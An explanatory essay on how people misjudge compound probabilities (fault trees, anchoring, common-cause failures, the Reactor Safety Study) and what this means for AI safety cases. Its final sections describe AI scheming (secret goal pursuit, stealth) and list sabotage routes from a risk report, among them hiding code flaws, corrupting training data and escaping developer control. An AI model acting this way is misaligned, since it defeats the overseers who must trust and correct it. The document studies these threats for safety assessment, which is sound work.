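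Of the 215 physicians studied by Arkes and colleagues, only one gave a joint estimate exactly equal to the product of the components. The 215 included a third group, whom the researchers asked for the components first, but this helped little. Requiring exact equality is a harsh test, since people round their answers, but the joint estimates were on average far above the products, which shows that rounding is not the main problem. Arkes and colleagues think the physicians either did not know the multiplication rule or did not recognise that it applied.

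Teaching the conjunction rule would solve only the first of these problems. The doctoral students in decision science had surely learned the rule, but most still broke it in the ranking task.

### What engineers rarely get to learn

Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, doubted that working from a more exact science than medicine helps engineers much when they combine design records, test results and past experience into one judgement about safety. His argument concerns the conditions under which anyone can become good at such a task. He based it on psychology textbooks and did no experiments of his own.

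Experts often solve problems by recognising patterns from earlier cases. To learn those patterns, they need to see many cases that fairly represent the ones they will judge later, and to find out whether their answers were right. The information they had at the time must also have some bearing on the answer. Weather forecasters meet these conditions, since they make a new forecast each day and learn whether the last one came true.

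An engineer who certifies very reliable systems cannot learn from experience how to judge their reliability. Strigini considers the claim, common in debates about critical software, that a product will probably fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. To learn to make this judgement, an engineer would need to have seen similar products convincingly achieve that rate, and nobody can observe one product for so long.

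A clean record is weak evidence that an expert's past judgements were good. Strigini imagines an expert who has declared twenty products very unlikely to cause an accident in the next 50 years, and so far none of them has. Suppose the expert put the probability at 0.1% for each product but the correct figure was 2%, twenty times as high. If accidents in different products are independent, the chance that all twenty get through the whole 50 years without one is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the expert would probably have a clean record despite the error.

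Engineers can learn to judge less reliable systems, but they need intuition least for these. Testing can show that a product runs for a year on average before failing, so there is little reason to rely on an expert's impression. Intuition becomes important when testing can't settle the matter, but experts have had the least chance to learn from their mistakes in those cases.

Evaluators of AI systems may get more feedback on single conditions than the engineers in Strigini's examples. A widely used assistant has many conversations in English, and someone who checks enough of them can find out whether harmful answers stay below one in ten thousand. Evaluators get much less feedback on a compound claim, because each system gives them only one outcome, which is whether it was safe under every condition. An evaluator who has judged ten systems has at most ten outcomes to learn from, and may never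 discover a failure under a condition that few users meet.

The direct evidence on engineers is scattered, and none of what Strigini reports involves joint probabilities. In a 1976 experiment, expert engineers predicted how high builders could raise an embankment before it collapsed. Their predictions fell into two clusters, and the actual height lay between them, outside each group's 95% confidence limits. In another study, software engineers consistently believed that they found more faults by running a program than by reading it, but the experiment's records showed that they found more by reading.

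Strigini acknowledged that he favoured research that takes a pessimistic view of human judgement, and that psychologists disagreed about how far its results apply. He used its experiments as counterexamples to the idea that people can generally trust expert intuition, not as a measure of how wrong any one expert will be. Without experiments on safety assessors' joint estimates, the case against trusting those estimates rests partly on the lack of feedback.

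### Which review tasks suit an expert

Strigini gives a reason to trust an expert who doubts a system more than one who vouches for it. Someone who predicts that a product will fall short of a very demanding target has probably seen products do so, whereas someone who predicts success may never have seen a confirmed case. This reasoning suits compound claims well, because one established failure refutes the whole claim. For example, if an engineer can describe how an assistant will fail with Portuguese-speaking children, others can test that prediction.

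Strigini also expects experts to be fairly reliable at finding errors. People are good at noticing cues, and an experienced reviewer has learned which ones point to a flaw in a design or an analysis. Strigini is more sceptical of experts' ability to estimate the probabilities of rare events and to judge from experience how strongly different factors are related.

His doubt about relationships weakens one of the main reasons for consulting subject experts, which is that they should know how the conditions depend on each other. Suppose a reviewer remembers eight AI systems that were unsafe in both English and Portuguese and concludes that failures in the two languages go together. The full record might look like this:

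| | Unsafe in Portuguese | Safe in Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 8 | 32 |
| Safe in English | 32 | 128 |

Of the 40 systems that were unsafe in English, eight (20%) were also unsafe in Portuguese. Of the 160 that were safe in English, 32 (also 20%) were unsafe in Portuguese. The two failures are therefore independent in this record, and eight memorable cases is the number expected by chance. Strigini warns that people build theories from cases like these without counting those where only one failure or neither occurred, and then explain away the exceptions. This is another reason to ask an expert who claims the failures are dependent to name the shared cause.

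Even when looking for errors, experts often miss what has been left out. They can recognise a flaw on the page if it resembles one they have seen before, but they are unlikely to notice a missing test or hazard unless they have learned what people typically omit. Strigini's example is a checklist for a control system whose inputs are either on or off. The tester switches on one input at a time, leaves the others off, and checks that the system responds correctly. For a controller with ten inputs, this tests only ten of the 1,024 possible settings, yet the procedure looks complete because it covers every input.

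## Judging whole engineered systems: fault trees, repeated exposure and accident inquiries

Anyone who judges the safety of a nuclear reactor has to estimate the reliability of the whole from that of its thousands of parts. In their 1974 article on judgement under uncertainty, Tversky and Kahneman predicted that people will tend to underestimate the chance of failure in such systems. A reactor or a human body malfunctions if any essential component fails, so with many components a failure can be likely even though each one is very reliable.

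They explained this by anchoring, in which people start from an initial value, here the reliability of a single part, and usually adjust it too little.

### From marbles to reactors

They had good evidence of anchoring. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen 10 typically answered 25%, and those who had seen 65 typically answered 45%.

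In another experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same numbers in ascending order. The typical estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest, which made their answers too low because the product was still growing. A product of probabilities shrinks with each step, so stopping early makes the estimate too high.

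Anchors also affect judgements of real dangers. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which people estimated the yearly number of American deaths from each of 40 causes. Some first read that motor accidents kill about 50,000 people a year, and others that electrocution kills about 1,000. Both figures were accurate, but the two groups' estimates for some causes differed by as much as a factor of five.

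There was much less evidence about complex systems. Tversky and Kahneman relied on Bar-Hillel's bets on marbles and a 1972 article by Cohen, Chesnick and Haran, and cited no experiment in which anyone judged a reactor or any other machine. They therefore inferred their prediction about reactors from simple gambles, and the later experiments with a button suggest that changing the story can reverse the error.

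Anchoring also requires a starting number. An engineer who knows a valve's failure rate has one, but a reviewer who reads only that a system is safe may not. That reviewer's answer will depend more on which failures come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people can grossly underestimate a risk when some of the dangers are hard to imagine or don't occur to them.

### A car that will not start

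Engineers try to avoid this problem by drawing a fault tree, a diagram with an unwanted event at the top and branches for the ways it could happen. They estimate a probability for each branch and combine the estimates. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when branches are missing.

They showed one group of students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. It had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. All three groups read that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

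Someone who noticed that branches were missing would add their share to "all other problems". The last column below shows how large that share should have been, judging by the answers of people who saw the full tree. The researchers also repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Participants | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share with full adjustment |
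|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

When branches were missing from the tree, people assigned most of those branches' share of failures to the branches that remained. For example, students blamed the battery for 26% of failures when they saw the full tree and for 43% when the starting system, ignition and mischief branches were missing.

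Slovic and colleagues write that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but their figures suggest that the mechanics did a little better. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved only 16%. The difference is uncertain because there were so few mechanics, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

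The groups were judging the same cars, so their answers should have agreed apart from chance differences between the people in them. The answers don't show how often cars fail for each reason, and the people who saw the full tree may have been wrong too.

In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree judged a car less likely to fail to start, counting all causes. If a safety report leaves out half the ways a system could fail, its readers may therefore think the whole system is safer, as well as misjudge which failures matter most.

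Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for why people give the last branch too little probability. The missing problems may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which branch a problem belongs to (ambiguity), and they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility).

This kind of trust can be reasonable. If a careful engineer has searched for every serious failure, a short list is evidence that few exist. But before trusting a developer's list in the same way, a reader needs to know how hard the developer looked.

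### Why naming a failure makes it seem more likely

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, gives a general account of these results. On this theory, people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability that a system is unsafe rather than safe is:

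s(unsafe) / (s(unsafe) + s(safe))

Suppose "unsafe" covers exactly two kinds of failure, F₁ and F₂, which cannot happen together. The theory then requires:

s(unsafe) ≤ s(F₁ or F₂) ≤ s(F₁) + s(F₂)

Mentioning the two failures in one description can raise their support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Asking people to judge each failure separately can raise the total further.

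In the car study, adding detail under a branch made little difference to people's estimates. But when the researchers split one branch into two and people judged each separately, they attributed about 30% more failures to the same problems. If they had given the single branch 10% of failures, for example, they would have given the two new branches about 13% in total.

The same thing could happen with an AI system. Suppose an evaluator's support for "safe under all conditions" is 9 and their support for "unsafe under at least one" is 1, so they judge the claim 90% probable. A colleague then asks them to consider three failures separately: harmful advice in Portuguese, a leak of private data through a tool, and an unsuitable answer to a child. If each has a support of 0.6, the total for failure rises to 1.8 and the judged probability of safety falls to 9 / 10.8, or about 83%, even though the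 evaluator has learned nothing new about the system.

Support theory describes how people judge probabilities, not how they should, so it doesn't imply that 83% is closer to the truth. Separate judgements can easily add up to too high a total. In the experiment with blue and yellow balls, people's estimates for four sequences that could not happen together came to 156%.

Slovic and colleagues give the example of an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about burying nuclear waste in a salt deposit by explaining how unlikely each possible leak is. The audience may instead leave thinking they had never realised so many things could go wrong.

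A developer can also use the effect to make a system seem safer, by listing each way a safeguard could stop a harmful answer while describing failure in a single phrase. Slovic and colleagues warn that people who present risks have considerable power over how others see those risks. They add that people may mislead themselves in the same way when they casually decide how to organise what they know.

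### Safe on every trip

Some claims cover many occasions instead of many parts. For example, the claim that someone will drive safely for a lifetime is true only if every one of tens of thousands of trips is safe. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein argued in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978) that people leave their seat belts off partly because they think about one trip at a time, and the chance of an accident on a single trip is too small to worry them.

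At the time, a fatal accident occurred about once in every 3.5 million trips that a person made, and a disabling injury about once in every 100,000. Over 50 years, or about 40,000 trips, these risks become substantial:

| | One trip | 40,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 in 3.5 million | about 1% |
| At least one disabling injury | 1 in 100,000 | about 33% |

In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime risk were more favourable towards seat belts and air bags than people who considered single trips. Slovic and colleagues did not know whether this attitude would last or lead anyone to wear a belt. The study is only indirect evidence that people combine probabilities incorrectly, because it measured their attitudes and not their estimates of the lifetime risk.

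The figure of 33% is based on every driver being equally likely to have an accident. Suppose instead that half of drivers have one fifth of the average risk on each trip and the other half have 1.8 times the average. The average risk per trip is unchanged, but the share of drivers who suffer at least one disabling injury falls to about 30%, because more of the injuries happen to the same people. Among the higher-risk half, the share is about 51%.

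Dangerous drivers may not learn from experience that they are dangerous. A driver with the average risk has about a 90% chance of making 10,000 trips, or more than 12 years of driving, without a disabling injury. For a driver with three times that risk, the chance is still 74%. Slovic and colleagues point out that poor drivers make trip after trip without mishap and take this as proof of their skill. Strigini argued that engineers who certify very reliable products have a similar problem with feedback.

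An AI assistant can also meet a safety standard for each conversation without being safe over many conversations. If an assistant gives one harmful answer in every 10,000 conversations, someone who has 1,000 conversations with it has about a 9.5% chance of receiving at least one. A company that serves a million conversations a day should expect about 100 harmful answers daily. An assistant that is safe in almost every conversation may therefore not be safe for almost every user, and readers who are given only the rate per conversation have to work out the risk per user themselves.

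### People who underestimate floods, and people who overestimate them

In *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues studied how people judge the risk of flooding over repeated exposure. A home with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years, if the years are independent. The researchers found two distinct groups, one that severely underestimated the cumulative risk and one that moderately overestimated it. The group that underestimated it also made riskier insurance choices.

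This matters when correcting evaluators' estimates. Suppose half the people asked about that home answer 5% and the other half 45%. Their average of 25% is almost exactly right, although everyone is badly wrong. Raising every estimate would improve the low ones and worsen the high ones. The average errors in many of the marble experiments could hide a similar split.

A better estimate may not change behaviour for long either. People often decide about flood insurance each year, after learning whether a flood came, and there is some evidence that this experience weakens the effect of thinking about a longer period. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar pattern with earthquake insurance, sales of which rise sharply after an earthquake and then fall steadily as memories fade.

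They also cite the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains seem to treat recent floods as the upper limit of what they need to worry about. An evaluator could make the same mistake by assuming that the worst answer seen in testing is the worst the assistant can give.

### Backups that fail together

Tversky and Kahneman's description of a complex system applies when every component is essential. Engineers add backups because components fail. The system then fails only if the main component and all its backups fail, which changes how dependence between components affects the probability of system failure.

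Suppose a reactor has five emergency cooling systems, and each has a 0.99 probability of working when needed. An evaluator might want to know whether all five will work, or whether at least one will.

| Five cooling systems | All five work | At least one works |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.951 | 0.9999999999 |
| Failures always occur together | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A shared cause makes a system's parts more likely to all work, as it does with the conditions of a safety claim, but also much more likely to all fail at once. An evaluator who multiplies the probabilities of linked events as if they were independent will therefore be too cautious about a claim that five linked conditions all hold, but far too confident that five linked backups will not all fail.

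When one event disables several safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause or common-mode failure. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The electrical cables that controlled the plant's safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five cooling systems.

Even a rare shared cause can account for almost all of the risk that every system fails. If the five systems in the table fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables all five, the probability of losing them all rises to about one in 10,000, which is a million times higher. Making each cooling system more reliable would hardly change that figure, but moving the cables apart could greatly reduce it.

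The same reasoning applies to an assistant with several safeguards. If two filters rely on the same model to recognise harmful requests, a request that gets past one will probably get past the other. The developer could test each filter thoroughly on its own and still learn little about how often both fail.

One part of a system can also depend on another. Designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Someone who judged the cargo compartment and the controls separately would have missed the danger, because it came from the connection between them.

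Safety measures can create a dependence too. Slovic and colleagues report that dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain. The floods that still happen then do so much more damage that the average yearly loss is higher than before. An estimate based on where people lived before the dams and levees were built would have been too optimistic. Similarly, users who learn that an assistant has a filter may stop checking its answers.

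NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that several common, nearly harmless events can combine into a disaster, and that such combinations are often a greater threat than one rare, dramatic event. Three independent events with a 10% probability each have a one-in-1,000 probability of occurring together, which is 100 times the probability of a one-in-100,000 event. A tester who changes one condition at a time would see each of the three events and find nothing seriously wrong.

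### Two official reviews

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the risk of serious accidents at American nuclear plants, including the probability that a reactor core would melt. A low estimate is correct only if the analysts have found every important route to a meltdown, judged how likely each one is, and allowed for causes that several routes share.

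The Lewis Committee reviewed the study in 1978. Slovic and colleagues quote its conclusion: "we are certain that the error bands are understated." An error band is the range within which the analysts expect the true value to lie. The committee could not say how much wider the bands should be. It blamed inadequate data, poor statistical treatment and an inconsistent way of carrying uncertainty through the calculation.

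Treating shared errors as independent can make a total look too precise. Suppose ten branches of a fault tree each contribute 1% to the probability of an accident, give or take 0.5 percentage points. If the ten errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is 10%, give or take about 1.6 points. But if all ten estimates depend on the same doubtful figure for one type of valve, they will be too high or too low together, and the total is 10%, give or take 5 points.

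The committee found that the study's uncertainty bands were too narrow, which means the analysts were too sure of their answer. The actual risk from reactors could have been higher or lower than they estimated. The review is therefore good evidence that experts were overconfident, but it does not show that they overestimated safety.

Slovic and colleagues think the way the analysts set their bands contributed to the problem. Experiments had already shown that the same procedure makes people overconfident. When people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value falls outside it in 20% to 50% of cases instead of 2%.

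A claim that many conditions all hold requires near-certainty about each one, and people's confidence is least reliable when they are nearly certain. In one study, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, and at a million to one they were right 90% of the time. A 20-minute lecture on probability improved their answers somewhat, but those given odds of at least 50 to 1 were still right only 83% of the time. These were lay people answering difficult questions, so the percentages don't apply directly to engineers, but they suggest that evaluators should be wary of component probabilities of 0.99 or more that come from judgement alone.

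In 1976 the physicist John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, raised a more basic objection to some analysts' estimates, which put the chance of a catastrophe as low as one in a billion per reactor each year. He argued that reactors are so complex that the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis makes such a tiny number meaningless. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a mistake, and the true risk in that case is one in 10,000, this possibility alone contributes a risk of one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated figure, so the evaluator's doubt about the analysis matters far more than anything in the fault tree.

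In the other review, the congressional Committee on Government Operations investigated the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam in Idaho. The engineers had been absolutely certain that they had solved the many serious problems that arose during construction, and the committee attributed the disaster to this unwarranted confidence.

The engineers had in effect accepted a compound claim, that they had solved every known problem and that no other serious one remained. Their repairs were also all on the same site, so one wrong belief about its geology could have undermined several of them at once. Slovic and colleagues add that engineers usually did not calculate a probability of failure for new dams, although about one in 300 fails when the reservoir first fills. The engineers could at least have started from that rate, which did not depend on their opinion of their own repairs.

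### What accidents cannot show

Such cases don't show that engineers usually overestimate the safety of complex systems, because investigators hear about the one dam in 300 that collapsed and not about the 299 that held. The engineers of those other dams may have been just as certain. Absolute certainty was still unjustified, but giving each dam a 99.7% chance of surviving would have been about right.

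A collection of accidents can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose reviewers approve 1,000 systems, 950 after sound reviews and 50 after careless ones. Accidents happen in 0.2% of the soundly reviewed systems and 10% of the others, which gives about two accidents in the first group and five in the second. Investigators who study all seven will find careless reviews behind about 70% of them, although only 5% of all reviews were careless. They will also miss the other 45 careless reviews, because those systems had no accidents.

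An accident may not settle what people should believe about the system that failed. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, poorly trained operators in a badly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's condition. Slovic and colleagues write that some people took the accident as proof that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others took it as confirmation that the many safety and containment systems worked.

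The Lewis Committee's review is less open to this objection because it examined an analysis of many reactors and came out the year before the accident at Three Mile Island. Its criticism of the error bands did not depend on an accident having happened. But the committee reviewed only one, unusually ambitious study, so its findings cannot show how often safety analysts make the same mistakes.

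## Compound claims in AI safety cases and risk assessments

Formal safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies, and researchers have drafted examples for the most capable AI models. For a small part of one draft, researchers tried to calculate how confident an evaluator could be in the conclusion.

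### A seven-day deadline

Barrett and colleagues started from a template by Goemans and colleagues for an AI system that is too weak to be much use to hackers. The template uses what safety researchers call an inability argument, which relies on what the system cannot do. The top claim is that deploying the system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. It rests on two sub-claims, both of which must be true. The first is that, even without safeguards, the system would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting. The second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

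A developer can test the first sub-claim before release but cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues therefore proposed watching for novel attacks after release. Barrett and colleagues developed this into a detailed hypothetical example in which the developer detects any new type of attack and takes the system offline within seven days. The example also includes an argument, based on past attacks, that a new one would not do more than $1 billion of harm in that time.

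The seven-day claim depends on three deadlines. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must update the safety case within five more, and the developer must take the system offline within one day after that. The deadlines add up to seven days only if each task starts as soon as the previous one ends. Barrett and colleagues state this assumption as a side-claim, which is a claim that must hold for a step in the argument to work. Each deadline also has its own evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, for example that a shutdown drill resembled real conditions.

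This small part of the safety case therefore has seven components, to which Barrett and colleagues gave illustrative probabilities:

| Deadline | Probability given the evidence | Side-claim about the evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

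The seventh component, that there is no delay between the tasks, has a probability of 0.8.

### Adding doubts and multiplying probabilities

Barrett and colleagues used two methods from Bloomfield and Rushby to estimate confidence in the seven-day claim from these components. The product method, which treats the components as independent, gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.17. The sum-of-doubts method gives zero, because the doubts about the seven components add up to 1.5.

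Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but the sum of doubts doesn't need it, because it gives a lower bound on the joint probability that holds whatever the dependence between the claims. Given only the seven numbers, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, the smallest of the seven. The product, 0.17, is one possibility within that range.

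The two methods almost agree when the components are highly probable. Suppose the evaluator wants 95% confidence in the seven-day claim and gives each component the same probability, p:

- Sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 0.9929
- Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927

Either way, each of the seven components needs a probability of about 99.3%, because the evaluator can accept a total doubt of only 5%, or about 0.7% per component. If one component is only 95% probable, the other six have to be certain.

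Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to reach 99.3% for any of these claims, and the seven components are only a small part of a safety case. With 70 components, each would need about 99.93%.

Such confidence is hard to justify, as the monitoring claim shows. The developer relies on monitoring because it can't foresee novel attacks. But to judge how much a monitoring failure would matter, it needs to estimate how likely those attacks are and how much harm they could do.

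### What the two methods get wrong

Barrett and colleagues raise several objections to their own calculation. The three tasks may share a team and a budget, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. The decision to take the system offline also depends on what the monitoring finds. The product method ignores these links, while adding up the doubts gives a result that holds even if the links are the worst possible.

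Another objection is that a more thorough safety case gets a lower score. If the developer had left out the four side-claims, the product would have been 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.43, which is two and a half times as high, even though the assumptions would have been just as doubtful. Leaving out an assumption has the same effect on the calculation as treating it as certain. A regulator who approved every case above a fixed score would reward developers for hiding their assumptions.

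Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise a score by hand if an argument is unusually careful. Barrett and colleagues accept that this brings in expert judgement but point out that it is subjective and makes assessments harder to compare.

Another problem with the calculation is that the developer could miss one of the three deadlines and still meet the seven-day limit. If detection takes two days, the update three and the shutdown one, the total is six days. Barrett and colleagues notice that a fast update leaves more time for the shutdown, but their formula still counts the seven-day claim as true only if every deadline is met. The result is therefore a minimum for the probability of finishing within seven days.

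An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the parts of an argument are only sufficient for its conclusion or also necessary. A claim that an assistant is safe in English and in Portuguese is false if either part is false. The seven-day claim can still be true if part of the argument for it is false, so a low joint probability for the parts is weaker evidence against it.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

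Engineers disagreed about quantifying confidence in safety cases long before anyone applied the practice to AI. Graydon and Holloway reviewed the methods and found that proponents usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or on historical cases. They also found that some methods gave implausible results, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system was ready for use.

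Bloomfield and Rushby don't think this criticism applies to their approach, because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound and their methods are conservative. These are reasonable precautions, but adding up the doubts is conservative only about how the components depend on each other. Suppose an evaluator gives each of the seven components a probability of 0.993 when the correct figure is 0.97. The method then gives a lower bound of about 0.95 for the joint probability, when the bound should be 0.79.

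Bloomfield and Rushby also concede that the final number means little by itself. They recommend using it to compare arguments or to decide where more work would help, and mainly for less critical systems. In the seven-day example, one doubt is that past attacks went undetected for weeks, and another is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues supposed that refuting the first doubt would raise the detection figure from 0.6 to 0.85, which would raise the overall product from 0.17 to 0.25. They supposed that refuting the second would raise the shutdown figure from 0.8 to 0.9, which would raise the product to 0.20. Under the product method, refuting the first doubt helps more whatever the other components are, because they multiply both results equally.

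Practitioners seem unconvinced by numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each claim depends on others. These can represent a shared team or budget, which the simpler methods can't, but they require many more probability estimates.

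Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, make the more basic criticism that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice. In the cyber template, for instance, the claim about novel attacks is linked directly to evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. Such a gap can hide many doubtful components. Barrett and colleagues needed seven in their example to fill only part of it.

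Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases tend to justify a system after its developer has built it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. This matters for compound claims because tests cover a limited number of conditions, while a good design decision may make a system safer under many at once, including some that nobody tested.

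They are also wary of writing separate safety cases for stages such as the initial training of a model, because the stages affect each other. Their own outline still divides the problem. To argue that a system will not have a catastrophic impact, they cover two dangers, deceptive behaviour by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction, and describe controls during development, at release and afterwards. They offer the outline as a basic illustration without probabilities, and they expect many numerical methods used in other industries to work poorly for AI.

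### When either of two claims would be enough

Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had a different structure. It concerned scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it was as good as the best humans at acting unnoticed and had a basic awareness of its own situation. It then argued that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

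Suppose an evaluator thinks it 90% probable that the model lacks the necessary stealth and 80% probable that it lacks the necessary awareness. If these are independent, the probability that it lacks at least one is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 98%. But if a model that has the stealth always has the awareness too, the probability is only 90%. The argument also depends on DeepMind's theory that severe harm requires both abilities. If the evaluator is 90% confident of that theory and treats it as independent of the rest, the probability that the whole argument holds is between 81% and 88%. Stronger evidence about the model's abilities can't raise that figure above 90%.

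Six outside reviewers, including Stephen Barrett of the cyber analysis, each spent about one day a week for three months examining DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they partly focus on the theory that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. One counterexample is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, although nobody was trying to hide anything. They also cite a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. This example is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe harm.

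According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the review also found that DeepMind's test tasks only weakly confirmed that the model lacked either ability to the degree that mattered.

The reviewers also noticed a gap in DeepMind's wider safety framework. It considers misuse by people, misalignment of the model, and the use of AI in AI research, but not combinations of these, such as a person misusing a misaligned model. A tester leaves the same gap by checking Portuguese, tools and child users one at a time.

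### Ten papers that share an assumption

A shared cause can make a compound claim more probable than the product of its parts' probabilities. But if several pieces of evidence for a single claim share a weakness, treating them as independent makes the claim look better supported than it is.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. People or agents would then combine the results into an overall safety assessment, a single estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every piece of research is correct about its own uncertainty.

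For example, ten research papers might each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. Together they would look convincing, but they may all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading in the same way.

Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but an invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of scheming, as judged before reading any studies. If it is not scheming, a study gives a reassuring result 90% of the time. If it is scheming, a study gives a reassuring result 45% of the time when the shared theory is right and 90% of the time when the theory is wrong. The theory has a 20% chance of being wrong.

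A single study would then reassure people about a scheming model 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 90% = 54% of the time. If an evaluator uses this correct figure for each of ten reassuring studies but treats the studies as independent, they will estimate the probability of scheming at about 0.07%. The correct answer is about 2.2%, more than 30 times as high. Another hundred studies with the same assumption would barely lower it, because almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the theory is right. One study that did not depend on the theory would help much more.

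Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI agents do the research. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may make the same mistakes, and they can produce too many papers for anyone to trace all the connections. Human reviewers may also share biases. Some connections are especially hard to find because papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent.

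Reading only a few key papers would make the connections simpler, but the assessment would then depend on which papers were chosen. Bowkis and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks as one possible tool. Their paper is an argument about what could go wrong, but they did not measure how often people or agents combine such evidence badly.

### A verdict of "very low"

Developers also publish risk reports that end in an overall verdict. Anthropic wrote one in early 2026 on its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed it. The subject was sabotage, meaning actions that the model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen:

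- doing generally poor work on safety research
- sabotaging particular safety projects
- hiding flaws in code to help later models
- corrupting the training data of later models
- escaping from the company's control and operating independently
- running without permission inside the company
- sabotaging research at other AI developers
- sabotaging decisions in major governments

The verdict was that the risk was "very low but not negligible". This holds only if the risk is low along each of the eight routes and no serious route is missing from the list.

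Anthropic made four general supporting claims. It claimed that the model's training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that tests found no evidence of such goals, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. It also claimed that the model's limited ability to reason secretly and plan ahead would make it very hard for the model to do serious harm despite the safeguards.

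Neither the verdict nor METR's ratings include a joint probability. METR rated each claim in words and separately judged the reasoning behind it. It called an issue significant if the issue created real uncertainty about a claim but did not affect the main conclusion.

| Claim | METR's view | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk is very low but not negligible | Agree | Significant issues |
| Low risk on all eight routes means low sabotage risk overall | Agree | Sufficient |
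| Little risk from poor safety work, corrupted training data or sabotage of governments | Mostly agree | Significant issues |
| Little risk from each of the other five routes | Agree | Sufficient |
| Training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Agree | Sufficient |
| Tests found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Sufficient |
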